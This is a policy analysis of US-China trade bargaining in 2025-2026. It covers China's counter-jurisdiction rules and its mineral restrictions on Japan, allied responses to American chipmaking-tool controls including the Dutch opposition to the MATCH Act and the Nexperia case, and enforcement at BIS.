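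The regulations of 13 April deal with foreign laws that reach into China's trade with other countries, such as American foreign direct product rules. They create a "Malicious Entity List" for anyone who promotes or helps carry out such measures, and claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" to China. The commerce ministry then issued its first order forbidding compliance with particular American sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

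China could now punish a company that drops a Chinese customer to comply with an American export control. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) calls ending a contract for this reason the highest-risk step a business can take under the new rules. The threat of punishment weakens American controls differently from bargaining, because it makes compliance riskier even for a company that expects the control to last.

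According to Morgan Lewis, the claim to jurisdiction abroad, the Malicious Entity List and the lower threshold of threatened harm are new, while the blocking orders and most of the penalties date back to measures from 2020 and 2021. The firm counts 67 foreign companies added to an older blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, in 2025, up from three in 2024. These annual totals don't show whether the surge began before or after Geneva. Many terms in the regulations remain undefined, and how much the regulations matter will depend on how often officials use them.

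In April 2026 Chinese officials also held initial talks with makers of solar-panel equipment about limiting exports of the most advanced technology to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar-panel components. Carnegie Endowment records that the commerce ministry had already put solar manufacturing equipment on a list of possible restrictions in 2022.

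On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites and apps, and exempts technology already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

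On 22 June 2026, China made its most direct move against American companies, putting ten on its export control list and barring 46 from government procurement. It was retaliating for a Pentagon decision to label leading Chinese technology firms as linked to the military. The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the companies the United States relies on to replace Chinese supply. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*, reports that the order forbids anyone, anywhere, to pass Chinese dual-use goods to the listed companies. If MP Materials and USA Rare Earth need Chinese equipment or materials to expand, the listing will slow projects meant to reduce China's mineral leverage.

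| Chinese measure | Date | What came just before | Earlier version, before the bargains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Japan | January 2026 | Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan | Embargo of 2010 |
| Supply-chain and counter-jurisdiction regulations | April 2026 | No single event | Blacklist of 2020; blocking rules and anti-sanctions law of 2021 |
| Possible limits on solar equipment | April 2026, talks only | No single event | Draft list of 2022 |
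| Listing of ten American firms | June 2026 | Pentagon listing of Chinese firms | Company blacklistings from 2023 |
| Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | October 2026 | No single event | Draft list of 2022, for other technologies |

All of these measures have roots in the years before Geneva, so it is hard to say that the bargains caused them. Their pace has picked up, but American restrictions had accelerated earlier.

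The measures are also evidence on whether the bargains made it profitable to build chokepoints. China has added legal controls to industries that it built for other reasons. It did not create its solar industry, for example, to withhold solar equipment. A regulation also costs little compared with a refinery. Some of China's largest efforts since Busan have aimed to reduce its own exposure to American controls. It told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity at home. Both steps make sense for a government that expects American controls to stay or to return.

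### The restrictions on Japan

China has applied its mineral controls most severely to Japan, which was not a party to the bargains. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's armed forces could respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan. It banned such exports to 20 named Japanese organisations in February and to another 20 in June, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

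In the first two months of the controls, Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell by 43 percent and rare-earth shipments by 78 percent, according to CSIS calculations from public data. The pattern has since been uneven. Gallium shipments resumed after four months, and *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) links the change to civilian demand. Magnet shipments fell 52.2 percent year on year in July and by much less in August, according to *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (China Economic Review, 2026).

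China's exports of yttrium, which is needed for chipmaking equipment and jet engines, show how precisely it targeted Japan. In the first nine months of 2026, exports to Japan fell by 98 percent, while total exports fell by only 26 percent, to 934 tonnes, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026). Those figures imply that combined shipments to all other countries more than doubled. Shipments to the United States roughly doubled, though from a very low level in 2025.

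| Product | Chinese shipments to Japan | Period in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium | None | From January to mid-year | Japan Today |
| Yttrium | 18 tonnes, against 887 a year earlier | January to September | Lianhe Zaobao |
| Unwrought tungsten | Down 94.7% on the year | August | China Economic Review |
| Rare-earth compounds | Down 48% on the year | August | China Economic Review |
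| Rare-earth magnets | 212 tonnes, down 17.1% on the year | August | China Economic Review |
| Germanium | No significant change | January to mid-year | Japan Today |

Japan found some rare earths elsewhere, but not enough. It imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium in the first half of 2026, 82 percent less than in the same period of 2024, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026). Japanese manufacturers had secured about two-thirds of the rare earths they needed, and Skillings (2026) reported that the shortfall could last into 2027. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan's yttrium stocks would run out within months, but the Japanese government denied this.

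China has cut exports of finished magnets much less than exports of the metals that go into them. According to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* (2026), Japanese magnet makers such as TDK and Shin-Etsu depend on Chinese inputs. Restricting the metals more than the magnets therefore also helps their Chinese competitors. Well before 2026, Japanese officials had similarly complained to Chou that China had cut gallium exports to Japan by 80 to 90 percent since 2023 in order to take over the next stage of production. China's foreign ministry, however, said in October that the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

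This is not clear evidence that China learned from the United States, because it did much the same to Japan in 2010, when no American example existed. But the 2010 cutoff was short and informal, while the present one rests on published rules and has lasted most of a year. China had acquired the legal means by the end of 2024 and had seen its export controls succeed in 2025, and either could explain the difference. The case does show that a truce with Washington did not lead Beijing to give up those controls. The Trump administration has asked China to send more rare earths to Japan as well, partly because American manufacturers depend on Japanese suppliers.

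### Waiting on the remote-access rule

In November 2026 the United States gave Beijing a reason to use its mineral controls again. The remote-access rule, which the Commerce Department announced on 16 November, threatened an important source of computing power for Chinese AI companies. The next day, China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

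A week later China extended its suspension of the December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027 rather than retaliate. The suspension was about to run out on 27 November, and Beijing could have hurt American industry by letting it lapse, without announcing anything new.

In December 2024, China answered new chip controls within a day by banning these same minerals. If American concessions had simply made Beijing bolder, it should have reacted at least as strongly in 2026. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports several reasons Chinese and American observers suggested for why it did not.

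Some signs point to restraint by Beijing. Xi faces a party congress in 2027 and has reason to want calm relations with Washington until then. He was due to meet Trump again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was showing patience while the United States decided what it wanted.

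Others suggest that Beijing was satisfied. Trump had just helped Jensen Huang return as head of Nvidia, which Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that the president believed in technology exports to them. But Wilder thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return, and that the return influenced at most when China announced it. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University denied that the extension was a reward.

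The extension looks most like a way to delay a decision. The original suspension lasted a year, but China extended it by two months, to a date 17 days after the rest of the truce expires. Zhou said that action remained possible and that the response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies, which nobody could measure until the United States began enforcing the rule. Zhao said Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further.

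China also gave up little by extending the suspension. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out that exporters still need licences and that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20 percent rate for China. China's commerce ministry replied that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures", but again took none immediately.

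In November, Beijing would behave the same way whether it was holding back for the sake of a summit or waiting until the damage was clear. The difference would show in January if the United States enforces the rule strictly and Chinese companies lose their rented computing power. If Beijing was only waiting, it would then act or demand something for not acting.

### Whether new supply makes the weapon weaker

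Some writers think China will lose its leverage by using it, because each cutoff pushes customers to find other suppliers. Their main example is the 2010 embargo, when China stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the disputed Senkaku Islands. China also cut its worldwide export quotas by 40 percent.

Buyers adapted quickly. Traders evaded the quotas, refineries switched catalysts and magnet makers used less rare earth. New American and Australian production then cut China's market share from over 90 percent to about 70 percent by 2014, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. China also lost a World Trade Organization case over its export restrictions that year.

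After losing the case in 2014, China merged its scattered producers into a few state-run giants and gained tighter control of output, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025). Other countries had opened mines, but much of the ore still needed Chinese processing. Chou puts China's share of production at 58 percent for light rare earths and 90 percent for heavy ones. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence puts its share of heavy rare-earth refining at more than 99 percent. Japan had put public money into the Australian producer Lynas after 2010, but Japanese manufacturers still ran short of rare earths in 2026.

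Some of what limited the damage in 2010 may not be available now. Evasion has become dangerous. In May 2026, Chinese authorities detained two employees of the Japanese company Fuji Electric over an alleged attempt to take rare-earth products out of the country. The new supply-chain regulations could also discourage companies from leaving China. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun thinks officials might treat moving a production line from China to Southeast Asia as an interruption of normal transactions.

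The current projects are larger and better funded than those of the 2010s, though most will take years. The US Defense Department gave Lynas $258 million for a heavy rare-earth refinery in Texas. In 2025, NioCorp was waiting for $780 million in government financing towards a $1.2 billion plant in Nebraska. Japan is investing $120 million in a French project. *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis* (Camba, 2025) reports an investment agreement between the United States and Australia, and up to $135 million from the US Energy Department for refining and recovery.

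Tonnages are harder to find than dollar figures, and those available are small. The Australian company Arafura has agreed to supply 850 tonnes a year of neodymium and praseodymium oxide, according to a notice carried with SMM's *China's Rare Earth Exports Up 6.7% in Sept, Imports Down Slightly Year-on-Year* (2026). Magnet makers need that oxide, but it contains none of the dysprosium, terbium or yttrium that Japan lacks. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) forecast that no Western gallium or germanium project would reach scale within a year and that meaningful output was years away. China still makes 99 percent of the world's primary gallium.

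If these dates hold, China's mineral controls will keep most of their leverage through the January deadline and probably through 2027. Light rare earths should become less of a problem first. Heavy rare earths and gallium, which defence and chip companies find hardest to replace, will take longer.

Each restriction nevertheless harms China even after it ends. American companies hit by tariffs in 2018 and 2019 took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier outside China, according to research described in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026). Many companies that spend the time and money to switch may keep their new suppliers even after China eases its controls. RSIS thinks this is why China tightens and loosens its controls by degrees and avoids a complete cutoff.

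China's main gain from the controls was political, in the American measures that Washington withdrew. The controls also brought in some extra money. The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026) reported from customs data that in the first ten months of 2026 China exported 8.7 percent less rare earth by weight than a year earlier but earned 46.4 percent more. The average price therefore rose about 60 percent. But the extra revenue was only $185 million, which is trivial for an economy of China's size, and higher prices help rival mines find investors.

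### How to tell learning from habit

The record so far fits two explanations. Beijing may have learned from American concessions to use its chokepoints more, or it may have already decided on this course by 2020 and would have followed it whatever the United States gave up.

From December 2024 to June 2026, China's main mineral measures against the United States all followed a new American restriction or tariff, as would be expected if Beijing retaliates by habit. If Beijing had concluded that American security controls were negotiable, it would have reason to go further, by withholding minerals when the United States had done nothing new and asking for the removal of an old control, such as the ban on advanced chipmaking equipment. An unprovoked cutoff with that demand would be strong evidence that the concessions had changed Beijing's expectations.

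The demand alone would be weaker evidence, because Chinese officials have made similar demands since 2022. It would be new for China to threaten to stop mineral shipments unless the United States removed a control it had kept for years.

An American refusal would be equally informative, but China has not yet faced a clear one while using its minerals as leverage. Suppose the United States enforces the remote-access rule, China cuts off gallium in response, and Washington still keeps the rule. If Beijing had been acting on a belief that Washington backs down, it should become more reluctant to try again. If it carried on as before, that belief was probably not its reason for acting.

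The deadlines of 10 and 27 January 2027 offer an early, imperfect test. China could renew its suspensions on the old terms, which would suggest that it still treats them as an exchange for the measures the United States suspended at Busan. It could instead renew them only if the United States withdraws the remote-access rule. That would fit China's habit of answering each new American measure, but if Washington agreed, it would be the first time Beijing had used minerals to get a major control on AI computing power removed.

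## Whether allies still follow US controls

American companies do not make every machine that a chip factory needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. ASML and Japan's Nikon sell older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Japan's Tokyo Electron sells tools that etch silicon wafers and coat them with thin films. Chinese companies make only about 1 percent of the lithography equipment that China needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. If the United States restricts its toolmakers but the Netherlands and Japan do not restrict theirs, Chinese chipmakers can still buy much of what they want.

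Even when an ally adopts a US control, it can leave a gap. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to older DUV machines and bought more than $13 billion of them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). They can use these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects.

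Maintenance is another gap. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in China's most advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Both keep engineers at these factories full time because the machines constantly need calibration and new parts.

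### The Cold War committee and the 2023 arrangement

Allies had doubts about American controls long before Washington began trading them. During the Cold War, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which lasted from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes COCOM as a "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty behind it, which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of banned technologies, such as computers, telecoms systems and metalworking machinery.

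American officials kept trying to lengthen the export control lists, especially when tensions rose, as after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the 1970s they also moved from controlling products to controlling the knowledge needed to make them, which brought in many civilian technologies. A 1976 report argued that even ordinary commercial computers should be controlled, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave the other supplier countries more reason to stop following them.

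Some companies broke the rules. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarine propellers had become much quieter. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg had sold the Soviets the milling machinery used to make them. Still, COCOM probably slowed the Soviet Union down. The official who directed the Pentagon's export control work estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to absorb the technology it did get, a weakness that China does not share.

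The worst quarrels came when Washington tried to force its allies to comply. In 1982 the Reagan administration, with little consultation, ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months, as ChinaTalk recounts.

COCOM's members agreed far more about the Soviet threat than US allies now agree about China, and they had much less trade to lose. Allies would therefore probably be somewhat reluctant to follow US controls today even if the United States had never suspended one.

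American officials courted reluctant allies for months, then published the October 2022 chip controls without their agreement, The Diplomat reported. The Netherlands and Japan reached an arrangement with the United States in 2023, and the Dutch government began to restrict exports of some DUV machines despite Chinese protests. In 2024 it added a licensing measure affecting ASML. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, that this measure was country-neutral, meaning it did not single out China.

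American rules on advanced chipmaking tools name China, and officials refuse licences by default, while Dutch officials judge each application on its merits. CSIS says that neither the Netherlands nor Japan can control items that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not cover. If so, they could add very few controls, because Russia is a member and has obstructed updates to the lists. But the Dutch government says it has adopted controls nationally as well as through multilateral bodies, so the legal obstacle seems smaller than CSIS suggests.

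### Predictions from Washington

Most of the warnings that bargaining will drive allies away come from American think tanks. In the summer of 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) presented a war game simulating how foreign governments might respond to future trade conflicts. Emily Kilcrease, who directs its economic security programme, said the other countries "froze" their efforts to depend less on China once the United States stopped pressing for them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China*. She thought that Japan and the Netherlands, which the United States had asked for years to tighten their controls, would have to ask how long the American position would last.

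A war game shows what its players think a government would do, and Kilcrease herself wondered how much of this would happen in the real world. Her colleagues Janet Egan and Michelle Nie described the present situation in CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026). They wrote that allies had been largely willing to tighten controls but now saw a president open to doing business with China and a Congress proposing new restrictions, which "made it seem like export controls are negotiable". This is an awkward concession for Egan and Nie, who want Congress to compel the allies.

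They also say that a restriction works only if every supplier adopts it, and that no country wants to be the first to give up Chinese customers. This problem would exist even if US policy were consistent, but doubts about Washington make it worse, because a government that moves early has to trust that the United States will not reopen its own sales a few months later.

### What allied governments have done since mid-2025

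The Netherlands has left its controls mostly unchanged. In November 2026 it still required licences for certain DUV machines, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has agreed to end servicing in advanced Chinese factories, which is the main thing Washington still wants from them.

The allies' position looks like the freeze that Kilcrease described, but it began too early for the bargains to have caused it. The Trump administration raised servicing with both governments in its first few months, before the London deal or the decision to reopen H20 sales. Biden officials had also tightened American controls first and given the two countries time to catch up. The bargains may still have hardened the allies' position.

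Dutch ministers justify their position on export controls by citing sovereignty. In May 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, answered parliamentary questions about the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would push allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking tools (Sjoerdsma 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*). He said the Netherlands shared its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology but preferred a "surgical" approach based on national security risks, and that each country is responsible for its own export control law. In June he raised the same objections with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). The dispute had not ended cooperation, as the Netherlands also joined a US chip pact that month.

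By late November the Dutch were campaigning openly against the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that the government was focused on making sure it did not pass. He and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, issued a declaration stressing the importance of consultations between their governments on export controls. Sjoerdsma told parliament the next day that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. In early December the cabinet wrote to Congress, as the lower house of the Dutch parliament had already done. Prime Minister Rob Jetten would not confirm or rule out using ASML's position as leverage against the United States, whose chipmakers also need ASML's machines, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*.

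Other European governments have backed the Dutch. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", and that Europe's controls had "no leakage". The French trade minister said that all EU instruments remained available, though France would not react impulsively. These remarks appear in Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. The newspaper is owned by the Chinese state and has a strong incentive to exaggerate disagreements among Western countries, but it was relaying Reuters and Bloomberg.

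None of these officials said that Washington had made its controls unreliable by trading them, though a minister lobbying Congress might well avoid that accusation even if he believed it. Dutch critics come closer to making it. They point out that Nvidia got permission to sell advanced chips to China while Congress wanted ASML to give up its sales there. They are mainly complaining about unfairness, but their evidence comes from the bargains.

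Japan's position is harder to read. Tokyo Electron and Nikon also stand to lose Chinese sales, yet there is no sign of a Japanese campaign against the bill like the Dutch one. Japan's main dispute in 2026 was with China, over January's mineral restrictions. Japan's trade minister said that month that the country was coordinating closely with the United States, according to Reuters' *Japan to Explain Stance on China’s Export Controls in US Next Week* (2026). By July, Japan had received less American support than it expected, and analysts thought Washington was holding back, according to The Star's *China’s pressure campaign tests Trump’s commitment to Japan* (2026). That disappointment resembles the fear of being left exposed, but Japan had angered China through its prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, not by following an American export control.

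There is even less evidence about South Korea's government. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix run factories in China that use foreign lithography machines. The MATCH Act, as introduced in the House, exempts existing factories that foreign companies own and operate, so South Korea has less reason than the Netherlands to fight the bill in public.

### Nexperia and the Affiliates Rule

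The case of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia most closely links an American control, an allied government and Chinese retaliation. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. BIS put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended those restrictions to Nexperia.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Nexperia and the Dutch economics ministry begin talks about security concerns over the company. |
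| 12 June 2025 | American officials tell Dutch officials that Nexperia will almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive. |
| 29 September 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, with a 60-day grace period for Nexperia. |
| 30 September 2025 | The Dutch economics minister issues an order giving the state power to block some of the company's decisions. |
| 1 October 2025 | Other Nexperia directors petition an Amsterdam court, which suspends the chief executive. |
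| 4 October 2025 | China restricts exports of Nexperia products made in China. |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule under the Busan truce. |
| 19 November 2025 | The Dutch minister suspends his order. |
| 11 February 2026 | The court orders an investigation of Nexperia and keeps its interim measures in place. |

The Dutch order came one day after the American rule, and many people assumed that the rule had caused it. The court's ruling gave them further grounds by quoting minutes of the June meeting, in which American officials called it "problematic" that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was still the Chinese owner (DutchNews.nl, *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June*, 2025). *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Zhang had resisted changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as a fully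 Dutch company and escape the new restrictions.

In *Vragen van de leden Kouwenhouven en Saris*, economics minister Karremans (2025) denied that American authorities had played any part in his decision to intervene at Nexperia. He said the ministry had received concrete signs in the second half of September that Zhang was improperly moving production, money and technology to a foreign business of his own and planned to scale down research in Europe. To stop this, the minister used the Goods Availability Act, which lets the government act to protect supplies. He said earlier talks with Washington had mostly been about Dutch worries that the Affiliates Rule would harm Nexperia.

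The court's findings give Karremans's account some independent support. The court acted on a petition from Zhang's fellow directors and later found reasonable grounds to doubt that the company had been run properly. It also said that the minister's order had not influenced its decision, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*. But its findings don't establish why Karremans acted when he did. He also declined to tell parliament what the two governments had said to each other about export controls, citing confidentiality.

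The rule probably made it more damaging to leave Zhang in charge, while his alleged transfers made the matter urgent. CSIS says American pressure over the rule led "in part" to the intervention, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

China's response hurt companies far from the Netherlands. Karremans described the response as a licence requirement, not a ban, but factories still run out of chips if they cannot get a licence in time. Honda shut plants in Mexico, and European carmakers feared they would have to stop production too.

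On 6 November, a week after the Busan meeting, the Dutch were still seeking an end to China's restrictions and an exemption for Nexperia from the Affiliates Rule, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Four days later BIS suspended the rule for everyone. When Karremans suspended his own order on 19 November, he spoke of constructive talks with China and of reports that Nexperia chips were being shipped again. Nexperia still had to tell the minister about certain transfers, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

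The Netherlands never adopted the Affiliates Rule and was glad to be free of it, so Nexperia is not a clear case of Washington deserting an ally that had followed its lead. But the Dutch had reason to find the episode unsettling. An American rule threatened one of their companies, and Washington suspended it six weeks later in a deal with Beijing, while the Dutch court case and the company's dispute with its Chinese owner continued.

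### The terms of the MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would end the practice of waiting for allies to catch up. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

The U.S. House version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) sets deadlines that run from the day the bill becomes law. American officials must begin talks with allied supplier countries immediately and list the equipment and factories concerned within 60 days. After 90 days they must brief Congress on progress and on possible incentives for allies. After 150 days they must either certify that all these countries have adopted matching controls or name the ones that have not.

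The United States would then apply its own controls to equipment from the countries it had named. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines themselves, on the principle of the foreign direct product rule, or restrict how foreign companies use essential American components. Any amount of controlled American content can bring a foreign machine under US jurisdiction. Officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

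The bill covers DUV immersion machines, which focus light through a layer of water, for all buyers in China. It also restricts parts and servicing for factories connected with Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and three other named companies. The sponsors have narrowed the bill since April. An early amendment dropped a countrywide ban on one kind of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

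As Zhang describes it, the Senate version requires compulsion only if diplomacy has been exhausted and further delay would materially undermine American security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Dutch could use that condition to avoid compulsion. ChinaTalk nevertheless considers the House and Senate versions identical in substance and different mainly in tone.

Under the latest change, the bill will no longer bar ASML and its competitors from servicing restricted tools, but they will need American permission, as Eastland reported. The House version already provided for licences, with an instruction to refuse them. The concession therefore seems to be the removal of that instruction, and its value to ASML will depend on how many licences BIS grants. The change also lets the administration offer China servicing licences in a trade deal.

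### Whether compulsion would replace trust or use it up

Supporters of the bill argue that the US has tried persuasion for long enough. American officials have negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still service tools in China's most advanced factories. A common deadline would also remove the fear of going first, because every supplier would face the same restrictions at about the same time. Egan and Nie accept that the bill will damage goodwill, but they think relationships that have survived sweeping tariffs will survive one more demand.

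ChinaTalk adds that the comparison with the 1982 pipeline dispute is weaker than it looks because European governments thought the pipeline vital to their energy security, while the MATCH Act threatens the revenue of particular companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments have also tacitly accepted that the United States may use its foreign direct product rules to stop smugglers from moving banned tools through other countries.

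ASML earns considerable revenue from China, though estimates vary. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives the highest figure for China's share of ASML's sales and reports a warning from the company's finance chief, Roger Dassen.

| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of sales in 2025 | 27%, 29.1% or 33% | CSIS, Zhang and IO+ |
| Expected share in 2026 | About 20% | Zhang |
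| Service revenue usually cited as at risk | $1 billion to $1.5 billion | IO+ |
| All Chinese sales at risk | Up to $9 billion | IO+ |
| Effect of a full servicing ban, according to Dassen | Revenue down 14–15%, operating income down 16–17% | IO+ |

The three figures for 2025 probably use different definitions, such as sales of machines alone or of machines and services together. Dassen's estimated loss of 14 or 15 percent must include other sales that ASML would lose along with the servicing, because the service revenue usually cited is only 3 or 4 percent of the €32.7 billion the company took in that year. Now that Congress has softened the clause, his estimate is the worst case.

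ASML could absorb even that. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 reached a record €11.7 billion, and its profit more than doubled in a year to €5 billion because of demand for AI chips. The Dutch government has more to fear from Chinese retaliation, which could hit companies outside lithography, as it did in the dispute over Nexperia.

China's new counter-jurisdiction regulations add to that risk, since Beijing could use them against ASML for obeying the MATCH Act. Sjoerdsma (2026) noted in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* that European law also offers some protection against other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he would not speculate about using it. In the worst case, ASML would be unable to obey American, Chinese and European rules at the same time.

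Opponents of the bill think that forcing allies to comply would weaken the cooperation that controls still depend on. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, writing for CSIS, note that the Netherlands and Japan took many of their earlier steps discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation. A public American ultimatum makes such discretion impossible. It also requires elected governments to change their laws under threat, after Trump has alarmed Europeans by talking of taking territory from a NATO ally. BIS may also lack the capacity to negotiate, because it has lost many of the experts who conducted earlier talks and has cut back staff contacts with foreign governments.

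The controls also might not achieve enough to justify this cost. Some experts told ChinaTalk that Chinese factories' advanced tools would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. But most of the engineers who service them in China are Chinese, and many could keep doing so for another employer. Replacement parts would be harder to find, particularly for lithography machines. Chinese memory-chip makers have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for about three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a ban on new sales would take time to hurt them. If the bill crippled them, it would also worsen a worldwide shortage of memory chips, which CSIS says raised prices by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

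Dassen, who has an obvious interest in opposing the bill, argues that it would push China to develop competing machines sooner. Egan and Nie reply that Chinese engineers already learn how to build such machines by working on ASML's. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the tool. In etching and deposition, ChinaTalk judges Chinese equipment to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, so a cutoff would mostly shift sales to Chinese suppliers. In lithography, China has no comparable alternative.

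Allies also have to decide whether to believe the threat. The House version makes the fallback controls mandatory, but the officials who would write and enforce them work for a president who wants calm relations with China. ChinaTalk expects them to do no more than the minimum. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, the 150 days would end in late May 2027 and the extension in late August. The Dutch might reasonably wait, hoping US priorities change again before then.

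The bill's assurance to allies is weaker than its threat. If a country adopts matching controls after the deadline, American officials "may" lift the ones they have imposed on its exports, but need not. If that country later weakens its controls, they must restore theirs within 60 days. In return, the bill would stop future administrations from relaxing America's own controls on chipmaking tools. That would partly answer the doubts Kilcrease described, although the House version expires after five years and does not stop Nvidia from selling chips.

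The Netherlands could still comply without accepting the principle. The House version of the bill recognises foreign controls that have "the same practical effect" as the American ones. The Dutch government could therefore keep a licensing rule that does not mention China, judge each application on its merits, and refuse nearly all those involving advanced Chinese factories. It introduced its earlier controls on DUV machines in much the same way, but that was before a Dutch minister went to Beijing and promised to stop the American bill.

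## Enforcement while the truce holds

Allied governments that doubt American controls can look at how Washington applies them. BIS has to add companies to the Entity List, decide licence applications, investigate suspicious buyers and fine violators. A government that wants calm relations with China can leave its rules unchanged and do less of this work, and outsiders may not notice for months. An agency that has lost experienced staff will also do less of it, whatever its leaders want. Since mid-2025, BIS has done less of this work for both reasons.

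### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions covered a named company and its branches but not its "legally distinct" subsidiaries, as Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary, and American suppliers could sell to it until BIS found and listed it too. Philip Luck of CSIS compared this work to whack-a-mole in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026).

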